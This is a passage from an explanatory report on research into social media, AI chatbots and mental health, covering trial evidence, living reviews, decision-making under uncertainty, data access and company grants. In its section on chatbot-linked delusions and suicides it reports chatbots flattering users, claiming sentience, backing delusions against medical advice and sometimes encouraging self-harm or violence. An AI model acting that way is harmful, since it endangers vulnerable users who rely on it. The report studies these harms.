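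The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that everyone benefits equally and that the benefit lasts. The fall in depression will be smaller if people near the cutoff gain less than others, and larger if they gain more. We can't tell which from an average effect, so researchers who call an effect of 0.2 trivial have no better evidence than those who equate it with a third of all depression.

Repeated studies have left the two camps arguing over a fairly narrow range of numbers. The experiments make it unlikely that giving up social media for a few weeks has a very large average effect. The camps now disagree mostly about whom the average describes and how large an effect has to be to matter.

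### The strongest recent evidence

In a review first released in 2023, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the literature did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health across the population. They also found that social media can both harm and help individuals. The US Surgeon General called for stronger limits on children's access in a May 2023 advisory, on the grounds that nobody had shown the platforms to be safe enough.

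*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared these reports with advice from the American Psychological Association. The three organisations cited 617 different academic articles, only four of which appeared in all three sets of references. Of the 355 articles mainly about social media, 17 percent used a method that could plausibly support a causal claim. Przybylski is a party to the dispute, but anyone can check the reference counts.

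Their chapter is part of the *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), which contains some of the best recent evidence on both sides. In a survey of 15-year-olds in 47 countries, Western European girls who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost one point lower, out of 10, than girls who used it for less than an hour. The gap was about half as large for girls elsewhere, and close to zero for boys outside Western Europe. Young people's well-being has fallen mainly in Western Europe and a few English-speaking countries, although teenagers elsewhere use social media just as much. Helliwell and colleagues conclude that heavy users are at risk, especially in those regions, and that social media explains an important part of the decline, but not all.

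Haidt and Rausch argue that social media is harmful, and openly compare their case to a prosecution. Their best new evidence on causation comes from natural experiments, in which something other than users' own choices determines who gets a technology first. Economists compared places in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that got fast internet earlier or later. In all four countries, mental health got worse after it arrived, most of all among young people and women. These results are less vulnerable to the objection that unhappy teenagers seek out social media. But fast internet also brings games, films and pornography, so the results don't isolate the effect of social media. An earlier study of Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 isolates that effect better, though Facebook then had little in common with TikTok.

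The evidence is mixed on whether heavier social media use comes before depression or after it. Odgers (2024) argued that young people with existing problems use social media more, rather than social media making them depressed. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't show this, and that several recent cohort studies found that heavier use preceded a rise in depression. They also report, in a note, that Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025; not the Cheng of the sycophancy experiments) found no such pattern in either sex.

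The evidence that heavy social media use harms some teenagers, particularly girls in Western countries, is stronger than it was in 2019. There is much less evidence that social media caused most of the decline in young people's mental health.

### Why so many studies did not bring agreement

Most researchers measured time spent on social media, and did it badly. Different measures of technology use agree poorly with one another, and Orben found the most negative correlations when people recalled their own use, which is the measure researchers use most. Measuring only time also treats an hour of chatting with friends the same as an hour of bullying. Chatbot studies that record only minutes or the number of messages have the same problem. But researchers who can get chat logs can read what people wrote and tell a homework question from a crisis.

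Most of the social media data were correlational, and the first large surveys of chatbot users have the same weakness. Folk and Dunn, for example, found that loneliness and chatbot use each predicted the other. AI researchers started running randomised trials sooner than social media researchers did. They can also run a model themselves and change one behaviour at a time, a kind of control that outside researchers rarely had over Instagram.

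The experiments were short and small. The average trial in Burnell and colleagues' meta-analysis had 173 participants. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, has about a 26 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from final scores alone. Participants also knew whether they had given up social media, so those who expected to feel better may have said that they did. Most chatbot trials have the same weaknesses.

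Averages in social media research hid the people at greatest risk. Researchers led by Luisa Fassi separated teenagers with clinical conditions from the general population. They warned through Stellenbosch University against designing prevention and regulation without knowing whether these measures work for "those who are most vulnerable". AI research has the same problem because ordinary samples contain few people who use chatbots in a strongly emotional way.

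Social media may also affect people who don't use it. If everyone at a school arranges to meet through Snapchat, a pupil without an account misses out, and one who quits the app loses touch. After Babel calls this a trap, and a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues supports the idea. American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. But the average student was willing to pay to have most students, themselves included, give up the apps.

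A trial that takes one person off social media can't detect an effect on the whole group. Suppose social media lowers the mood of everyone at a school by 0.3 standard deviations, because friends meet less often, and lowers its users' mood by a further 0.1. A trial of individual quitting would find a benefit of 0.1, but removing social media from the whole school would raise users' mood by 0.4. To measure the full effect, researchers have to randomise whole schools, which requires more participants because pupils at the same school resemble each other. With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.02 between schoolmates' moods, a trial needs about three times as many participants as one that randomises individuals.

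This problem is probably milder for companion chatbots, since a chatbot is no less useful to someone whose friends don't use one. But a teenager whose friends all confide in chatbots may find that nobody needs to talk to them any more, and none of the loneliness trials could have detected this effect.

Finally, companies held the best data. According to lawsuit documents cited by Haidt and Rausch, Meta ran an experiment in 2020 and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Outsiders learned of it in November 2025. Meta had dismissed the results as tainted by negative media coverage. This was a reasonable concern, since the coverage could have shaped participants' expectations, but other researchers could have tested it if they had known about the experiment. AI companies hold similar data, though OpenAI has published some.

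Mansfield (2025) warns that governments have already based health policies on inconsistent or non-causal evidence of online harm, and recommends that researchers studying newer technologies tackle specific problems one at a time. Chatbot researchers could usefully start by naming the group, behaviour and outcome they will study before collecting data. The debate over social media took years to narrow from "screens and well-being" to "girls, Instagram and depression".

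### What a living review would add

A living review is one that researchers keep updating as new studies appear, using search and inclusion rules they set in advance. An ordinary review starts going out of date when the search for studies ends. If a sixth trial with 800 people per group found no effect, the pooled effect in the invented example would fall from 0.17 to 0.13, but people relying on an ordinary review would go on citing 0.17.

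Two projects in the social media dispute resemble this. *Social Media and Mental Health* is a public document in which Haidt, Rausch and Twenge collect the abstracts of relevant articles. It is open and up to date, but it lists the articles they have found, and they are known for arguing one side. In *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*, Jané announced a living meta-analysis of how reducing social media use affects anxiety and depression. He promised to add new research, and to correct coding errors or change the statistical model if others showed him something better.

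A shared dataset of this kind would have shortened the argument over Ferguson's paper. Anyone who thought he had recorded an effect wrongly could have pointed to the row in a spreadsheet, and everyone could have seen how much the correction changed the average. It would also have allowed a fairer test of the claim about duration. Critics proposed that claim after seeing the 27 results, so those results can't properly confirm it, but trials published afterwards could. Researchers running a living review could register the prediction and check it as new trials came in.

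A review of AI trials should record which model each trial used and when. Reviewers could then estimate whether effects change as models do, instead of averaging results from a 2023 chatbot with those from a 2026 one. They could also record results by age, sex and loneliness at the start of the trial, so that nobody has to reconstruct them later.

Frequent updating can raise the risk of a false positive. If the true effect is zero and reviewers test the pooled result at the 5 percent threshold after each of five equal batches of data, they have a 14 percent chance of getting a significant result at least once. They can use a stricter threshold, or report the estimate and its interval at each update without declaring whether there is an effect. Updating also can't remove a flaw that every trial shares, such as the effect of participants' expectations, so reviewers may help most by asking for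 a different kind of trial.

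## Acting before the evidence is settled

Better questionnaires, larger trials, independent replications and living reviews all take time. The main objection to waiting for the field to settle a question is that people may be harmed before it does.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that scientists' conservative rules about evidence have "a serious chance of getting us killed" when applied to AI, which changes much faster than researchers can study it. Her warning is about catastrophes rather than harms like loneliness. She also sees some hope in the speed, because each new model gives researchers more to test, so scientific agreement might keep pace.

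The Center for Humane Technology argues for acting early by pointing to social media, where "the cast-iron evidence came too late" to protect the teenagers who grew up with it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so any harm could spread faster this time. The comparison is weaker than the Center suggests, because researchers still disagree about how much harm social media did. But that disagreement supports a related worry that a conclusive answer may never come.

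Acting can require less certainty than drawing a scientific conclusion. A company may be right to change its chatbot even if nobody knows whether chatbots cause delusions.

### Orben and Matias's proposals

Amy Orben, who found only tiny associations between teenagers' technology use and their well-being, has argued that research on such questions is too slow. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017. A London coroner's inquest attributed her death to depression and "the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether such content does harm.

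Researchers describe a cycle, summarised by the University of Cambridge, in which technology companies spend too little on safety research and withhold data, so independent scientists can't produce causal evidence in time. Governments then lack grounds to regulate, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research. Some companies have allegedly refused to fund safety work without causal evidence, while also declining to fund the research that could provide it. Tobacco companies used doubt in a similar way.

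Orben and Matias want governments or charities to set up registries where the public can report harm from technology, as people already report polluted rivers and car crashes. They also want information about AI added to existing records, such as those of deaths and domestic violence. Using existing records would avoid relying on volunteers, but it would require a comparison group. If 30 percent of young people who died by suicide had confided in a chatbot, we would still need to know what share of equally distressed young people who survived had done the same.

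Their most ambitious proposal is "minimum viable evidence", a threshold for starting to test remedies before anyone has proved the harm. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts in "science courts" would set the threshold. Researchers would then test remedies while they studied the harm. If a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests, the threshold would fall. This rule would give companies a reason to cooperate, although obstruction is only weak evidence that a product is harmful. The penalty is modest because meeting the threshold leads to a test of remedies rather than a ban.

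A final proposal is to keep ranked lists of possible harms, modelled on lists of hazardous chemicals that encourage manufacturers to find safer alternatives. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* explains how such a list would work. Early reports of severe incidents would put a product design on the list, and new evidence would move it up or down or remove it. Scientists could use the list to choose what to study and to justify grant applications, and designers could start on a fix before any regulator required one.

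### A worked decision

Suppose a chatbot feature has a 50 percent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, leaving it in place for a certain period does 10 units of harm. A measure that prevents the harm causes inconvenience equivalent to 4 units of harm over the same period. A study that takes a fraction f of the period will show for certain whether the feature is harmful.

If the company waits for the study, the expected harm in the meantime is 0.5 × 10f, or 5f. There is then a 50 percent chance that the study finds harm and the company adopts the measure for the rest of the period, which adds 0.5 × 4(1 − f) on average. The total is

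5f + 2(1 − f) = 2 + 3f

If the company adopts the measure provisionally, it pays 4f during the study and keeps the measure afterwards only if the study finds harm:

4f + 2(1 − f) = 2 + 2f

Adopting the measure permanently leads to a loss of 4, and never acting leads to a loss of 5. Acting provisionally therefore gives the smallest loss unless the study takes the whole period. Waiting is better than acting permanently only if the study takes less than two-thirds of the period. If the study takes the whole period, waiting leads to a loss of 5, the same as never acting.

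The calculation assumes that costs build up evenly, that the measure works fully and at once, and that the company can drop it for free. It also assumes that the study costs nothing, is always right and takes equally long whether or not the measure is in place. The table gives the expected costs when some of these assumptions are changed, for a study that takes half the period.

| Measure | Never act | Wait for the study | Act provisionally | Act permanently |
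|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Costs 7 instead of 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 5.25 | 7 |
| Prevents only 60 percent of the harm | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Costs 1.5 to undo | 5 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |

In the last three rows, waiting becomes the best choice. A measure that is easy to undo is worth adopting during the study when its burden is smaller than the harm it prevents multiplied by the probability that the harm is real. A measure with a burden of 4 that prevents a harm of 10 is worth adopting if that probability is above 40 percent. If the burden is only 0.1, the threshold falls to 1 percent. A panel that set a single evidence threshold for every remedy would therefore get many decisions wrong.

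A measure that covers every user also leaves researchers without a comparison group. If the company instead gives it to a random half of users during the study, the expected cost is 2 + 2.5f, where f is the fraction of the period the study takes. For a study that takes half the period, that is 3.25. If randomising shortens the study to two-fifths of the period, the expected cost falls to 3, the same as covering everyone in the original example. This is a good argument for testing remedies early, as Orben and Matias propose.

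### Delusions and suicides linked to chatbots

Reports of delusions and suicides linked to chatbots are a hard test of these ideas, because the possible harm is severe and the evidence that chatbots cause it is weak.

Case reports can document in detail what happened to one person. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department during a manic episode. In the excerpts they had from his conversations, a chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. But they describe the episode as substance-induced, so the chatbot may have made it worse without starting it.

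*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) lists another case, in which a patient relapsed after going back to a chatbot. When a symptom returns after a patient restarts a drug, doctors take that as a fairly strong sign that the drug is responsible. But this patient had also stopped taking antipsychotics, which could explain the relapse without the chatbot. Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case establishes that AI caused a delusion.

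*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, one of whom died by suicide. A language model labelled the messages, and in a sample its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78 percent of the time. The chatbots flattered or affirmed users in more than 70 percent of their messages and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21 percent.

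The researchers also found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10 percent. The chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in 17 percent of cases according to one passage of the paper and 33 percent according to another, so neither figure is safe to quote alone.

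In the logs Moore and colleagues studied, conversations lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Expressing interest might have prolonged the conversation, or people who were already absorbed might have been more likely to express it. The study excluded logs without signs of delusion, so it can't show how common delusions are among users. To find out which chatbot behaviours are associated with delusions, researchers would need logs from equally heavy users who stayed well.

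Patient records come closer to a count of cases. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness. According to PsyPost, they identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use, including 11 whose delusions got worse. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 215,712 patients at a US medical centre and found 28 whose chatbot use appeared to worsen psychosis. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and brought on new symptoms in only 3, who had previously been healthy.

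These counts could be too low, because doctors write about chatbots only if the subject comes up, or too high, because a doctor may blame a chatbot for a psychosis that would have worsened anyway. Trends are also hard to interpret. Of the 28 American cases, 24 date from after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, but by then more people were using chatbots and doctors had heard more about the problem.

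Company figures cover far more people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 800 million weekly users, those shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

Some of these people will be false positives, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 0.05 percent of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.03 percent of everyone else. It will flag 0.07 percent of users, and 43 percent of those will be false positives. Even a perfect detector would mostly count people in distress, whatever the cause, since people had psychosis and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed.

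Bergson and colleagues write that their rate of 0.013 percent "converges with" OpenAI's figure, but the two aren't comparable. Theirs is the share of mental health patients whose doctors linked worsening psychosis to a chatbot over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of ChatGPT users who show possible symptoms in a week.

Surveys have a different problem. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is alarming if accurate, but nobody can check what the chatbots wrote without seeing the conversations.

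Courts haven't settled the question of causation either. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records on an app maker's website, reports that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. Several families settled with Character.AI, so no judge or jury decided whether its chatbots had caused the harm. New cases continue to arrive, including a suit against Google by the parents of a 13-year-old in North Carolina who had talked to its AI about suicide for months (Love, 2026, *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*).

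### Which measures this evidence justified

The evidence was easily strong enough to justify stopping chatbots from encouraging suicide. Such messages don't benefit users, so even a small chance that they contribute to a death is reason enough to prevent them.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians, expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65 to 80 percent less common. Clinicians found that the new model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. These figures measure the chatbot's replies, and nobody has shown how many people the changes helped.

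Other researchers can check whether the problem persists. *DelusionEval* (2026) took conversations from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, gave 677 excerpts to newer chatbots and examined how they continued the conversations. The chatbots still showed behaviours typical of these spirals. A company could use such a test to compare remedies within days, but only a study of people could show whether remedies that improve the score also prevent delusions.

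It was also reasonable to ask psychiatrists to discuss chatbot use with their patients. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who worked on the Danish study, argues in Aarhus University's *New research* that enough is known to urge caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Asking about chatbot use takes a minute, doctors can stop doing it at any time, and the answers would help researchers work out how common the problem is.

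Some other measures have weaker support. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots never claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic attachment. Most users would lose little if chatbots stopped falsely claiming to be sentient. A rule against expressing friendship would change many harmless conversations based on a correlation among 19 people, so a company should first test it on a random half of willing users.

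They also suggest that hotline numbers may not work for everyone, because many of their participants had repeated crises. That is plausible, but people helped early by a hotline would have been less likely to end up in a study of serious harm.

Character.AI took a more disruptive step when it announced that it would end open-ended role-play chats for users under 18. This is defensible because the chats could cause severe harm, but *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that people may grieve when they suddenly lose an AI they rely on, and that the risk may be greater for those with delusions about it. Withdrawing access gradually, in random order, would give teenagers time to adjust and let researchers compare those who had lost access with those who still had it.

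### How drug regulators treat a report

Drug regulators have long dealt with reports of harm whose cause is uncertain. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to systems such as the UK's Yellow Card scheme without having to show that the drug was responsible. Regulators treat these reports as reasons to investigate.

Drug safety researchers can find suspicious patterns by comparing reports about different drugs, and the same method could work for chatbots. Suppose a registry holds 400 reports about one chatbot, 40 of which mention delusions, and 2,000 reports about other chatbots, 60 of which do. Delusions appear in 10 percent of the first chatbot's reports and 3 percent of the others', a ratio of 3.3. Drug safety researchers often consider a ratio above 2 worth investigating if there are enough cases.

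The ratio doesn't mean that the first chatbot is 3.3 times as dangerous, because it may attract more vulnerable users, or a news story may have prompted people to report it. Østergaard thinks that part of the rise in cases recorded in Denmark reflects greater awareness among staff, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. Investigators would therefore read the individual cases, look for other explanations and, if the concern remained, compare users with similar people who didn't use the product. For a drug, the outcome might be no action, a new warning, a restriction or withdrawal from the market.

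This system suits drugs better than chatbots in some ways. A pill's ingredients stay the same, and prescriptions give a rough idea of how many people take it. A company can change a chatbot overnight, so a report would need to record the date and model version. But unlike pills, chatbots leave a written record of every exchange. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on harmful incidents, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Borderline cases would be especially useful because data on harmful incidents alone can't show which warning signs usually aren't followed by harm.

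### The case against acting early

Hasty rules can take away something that helps. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites a meta-analysis of 39 trials of AI chatbots for depression and anxiety that found benefits of about 0.3 standard deviations. Comparisons with waiting lists can inflate such figures, but a ban on emotional support from chatbots could still take help away from many people who have no therapist. Case reports would not show that loss.

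Weak evidence can also come to be treated as fact. Augustin and colleagues call their account of how chatbots might feed delusions a hypothesis. Dupré (2026) covered it for Futurism, a technology news site, under the headline *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*. The full headline of another of her articles, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, published in October, included the claim that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, although the paper it covered had only linked extensive use to bad outcomes.

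Researchers also help make tentative evidence look settled. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an expert commentary about no particular patient as case 21 and a review article as case 22. Some of the people in Moore and colleagues' sample had already appeared in news stories, and other researchers have built reviews from news stories. A reader who adds up the cases across papers may therefore count the same few people several times.

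*From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) and the Center for Humane Technology draw almost opposite lessons from social media. The paper argues that flawed research led people to misunderstand the harms, and that AI researchers should fix those flaws before many new studies repeat them. Cotra fears delay but also defends high standards. In Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that if policymakers relied less on science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI thoughtfully.

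These are strong arguments against permanent rules based on weak evidence, but they are weaker against a low-burden trial of a remedy that ends on a fixed date. The main danger is that the measure stays in place after that date. In the original example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the company or regulator keeps a provisional measure even after the study finds no harm. If the study takes half the period, this raises the expected loss from acting provisionally from 3 to 3.5, which is no better than waiting. Whoever adopts such a measure should therefore announce in advance when it will expire and which results would justify renewing it.

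## Access to company data and independence from funders

When an AI company adopts a safety measure provisionally, someone has to find out whether it works, and often only the company can. These companies hold complete conversations, records of how each person's use changes over the years, and the results of experiments that give different users different versions of a product. Outsiders can test the model, but they can't see this data unless the company or its users share it.

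Company experiments are the hardest part for outside researchers to match. Suppose a company has a million users and gives a new memory feature to half of them at random. By the 16/d² rule, it can detect an effect as small as about 0.006 standard deviations on anything it records automatically, such as how often people chat after midnight. An outside team with 400 people per group can detect an effect as small as 0.2. The company would still need a questionnaire to learn whether users became lonelier, but it can send one to as many users as it likes.

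Phang and colleagues had this kind of access because several of them worked at OpenAI. They linked survey answers to each person's ChatGPT account, so they could compare people's reported use with their actual use. For the study, they stored a language model's labels for each conversation but not the text, so critics who doubt the labels can't reanalyse the conversations. But the team published the labelling model's instructions, which other researchers can apply to conversations they collect themselves.

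Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on chatbot use contain only summary statistics, which outsiders can't reanalyse. A second team also can't draw its own sample of accounts and repeat the work, so each report remains one team's result, however many users it covers.

### Five routes to conversations

| Route | What it covers | Main bias | Privacy cost |
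|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership with a company | Potentially every user and every product test | The company picks its partners and can end the access | Low if researchers see only labels or totals |
| Donated chats | Full histories, usually from about a thousand people or fewer | Some kinds of people are more willing to share | High, because histories cover health, relationships and other people |
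| Public collections | Millions of conversations, mostly one per person | Users know that strangers may read them | High and permanent, because nobody can recall published text |
| Panels | Several chatbots and, potentially, the same people for years | People who join panels may be unusual | Similar to donation, and the panel's owner also handles the data |
| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Non-public data from the largest online services | Only research on certain risks qualifies | Depends on the safeguards that regulators require |

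Partnerships with companies provide the best data, but only while the company is willing to share it. Twitter withdrew free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A UK taskforce co-chaired by Amy Orben concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

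Researchers can avoid depending on the company by asking users to donate their conversations. People in the EU have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, and ChatGPT lets users download their whole history. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 825,000 exchanges from 300 people in the United States and four European countries. They paid each person $5 for the conversations and at most $12 in total, so payments came to no more than $3,600. Participants had written most of the messages before they heard of the study, so they had little reason to write for an audience.

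Full chat histories also show how use changes over time. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which people followed at least one suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected donated histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of conversations in which users mainly expressed themselves, rather than asking for information or giving ChatGPT a task, rose from a few percent to a fifth or more in all four countries. But the donors all did paid online piecework, and two-thirds were men, so they don't represent their countries' populations.

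Most people will not donate their chat histories to researchers. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible people on a paid research site had completed an earlier study and donated their ChatGPT histories. The researchers contacted those 767 again and obtained 425 histories, or 15 percent of the 2,884.

Refusals to share data matter most when they are related to the outcome being studied. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared Character.AI users who donated their chats with those who didn't. Donors were more likely to be single, to have used the app for a long time and to have confided in it. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate, as were the most intensive users. If 20 percent of an app's users are lonely, and 40 percent of lonely users donate but 20 percent of the others do, a third of donors will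 be lonely. The researchers used a statistical model of who donates to correct for this, but any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who didn't donate.

Deleting names doesn't make a history anonymous, because someone who mentions their illness, job and town may be easy to recognise. Karnam and colleagues keep their data on secure servers, share them with nobody and will delete them within three years of the project's end. These are sensible promises to the people who donated their data, but critics can't check the labels now, and nobody will be able to check them once the data are deleted.

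Reusing donated data has a different drawback. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, draws on the same 202,590 conversations as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. Reusing the data makes good use of sensitive material, but if both papers reported the same habit among users, their agreement would not show that the habit exists beyond that sample.

WildChat is a collection of conversations that anyone can reanalyse, from a chatbot service whose users knew that their conversations would be shared. It contains 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, but about 95 percent of users have only one conversation. Karnam and colleagues found just 837 people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, about one user in 3,200. Even they averaged only 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 among the ChatGPT donors. WildChat is useful for studying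 how a model replies, but it has little data on people who use the same chatbot every night.

Panels recruit people who agree to share data repeatedly. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from Measure Protocol, a company that pays people to share them. A panel recruited at random from the whole population would be better for studying loneliness. Some members would still refuse to share their chats, but researchers would already have their answers about loneliness and could compare them with the answers of members who shared.

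### What Article 40 covers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission made ChatGPT the first AI chatbot in that group, Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The decision doesn't cover companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. The DSA can also apply to AI features within services the Commission had already designated, such as the AI summaries in Google Search.

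The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, which leaves it unclear whether the DSA's rules cover ordinary chat, the function most relevant to this research. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million Europeans who search with ChatGPT are only some of its users, and that ordinary chat doesn't necessarily search the web. They think there is a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers might get data on how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not on how it talks to lonely people.

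Article 40 gives researchers two main routes to data. Paragraph 12 covers public data, which is of little use for studying private conversations. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, but only for researchers vetted by a national regulator. The European Commission (2025) requires them to belong to a research institution, to study "systemic risks" or the measures against them, and to publish their results free of charge. Risks to minors and to mental well-being can qualify. Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests, which could be hard to show for anyone with a grant from an AI company.

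Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that their team asked for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator, which handles most large platforms, rejected the request on 19 February 2026. The application failed on five of seven counts, including proof that the applicants were eligible researchers, because some documents were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that researchers should treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and data security staff from the start.

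National regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access. Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), his notes on a conference talk in mid-September, reported that regulators still hadn't approved any applications. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google. These last two accounts contradict each other, and AlgorithmWatch may only have applied for access.

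The full process can take up to 175 working days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*. A team that applies for ChatGPT data in early January 2027 might therefore wait until September. Goanta and Iamnitchi also expect contracts to forbid researchers from sharing the data outside their team, even with peer reviewers. Anyone who wanted to check the analysis would have to apply separately.

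### OpenAI's grants and their terms

OpenAI also pays outside researchers to study its products' effects. Its first programme on mental health was open from 1 to 19 December 2025. It offered up to $2 million in total, in awards of $5,000 to $100,000, and attracted more than 1,000 applications (OpenAI, *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, 2025). If every award were the maximum, $2 million would fund 20 applicants, fewer than one in fifty.

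OpenAI's *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026) followed in January 2026 and was for charities and research organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The largest programme, described in OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), accepted applications from 8 September to 6 October and was due to notify winners by 13 November. The table compares these three programmes with the Economic Research Exchange, a programme for economists that OpenAI (2026) announced in June.

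| Programme | Total | Each award | Who chooses | Who gets the findings | Company data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Up to $2 million | $5,000 to $100,000 | OpenAI's internal panel | The call sets no order | None offered |
| Youth in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | €500,000 | €25,000 to €100,000 | A council, then legal and communications staff | Winners must be willing to share them, and they feed into product and policy work | None offered |
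| Teenagers | $5 million | Up to $1 million | Internal experts and advisers | OpenAI gets a progress update, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report | None offered |
| Economic Research Exchange | Not stated | $25,000 plus $7,500 a month | OpenAI | OpenAI gets intermediate findings and reviews publications | Usage data under a confidentiality agreement |

Some terms of OpenAI's grant programme on teenagers support independent research. Reviewers are supposed to reward projects that can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not these favour AI companies, and applicants must disclose conflicts of interest. But reviewers also consider how well a project complements OpenAI's research agenda, and may prefer studies of ChatGPT. OpenAI "strongly" encourages researchers to publish but doesn't require it. The published terms don't give OpenAI a veto over publication, but they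 allow a grant agreement to add further conditions, so applicants should read that agreement before accepting it.

The blog post *The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026) criticises the programme for not requiring preregistration. It also notes that OpenAI wants the progress update in the first quarter of 2027, at most about four and a half months after notifying winners. A team that needs ethics approval and parents' consent could hardly have more than survey or interview results by then. But a year-long study could begin in that time, and OpenAI asks for early findings only "where appropriate".

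The economists get data that the other researchers don't. In return, they have to coordinate publication through OpenAI's review process, though they keep control of their study's design and analysis. A year-long project would receive $115,000, including $90,000 for a research assistant or contractor. OpenAI says it will not share conversations "under any circumstances". Usage data may be enough to study how AI affects small businesses, but they can't show which users are in distress.

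Other companies have run similar programmes. In 2019 Meta gave six scientists $50,000 each to study Instagram, safety and well-being. Public funders tend to pay more per project. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) was $642,918 in 2024. But public money doesn't come with company data, so a well-funded university team may still have to rely on chats that users donate.

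### The charge of grantwashing

The figures for Meta and NIMH come from Matias and Epps's 2025 Tech Policy Press article about the mental health programme, *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*. They define grantwashing as committing "a pittance" to research that can't succeed because the company withholds the necessary information and resources. Matias also co-wrote, with Orben, the proposals for acting on less evidence.

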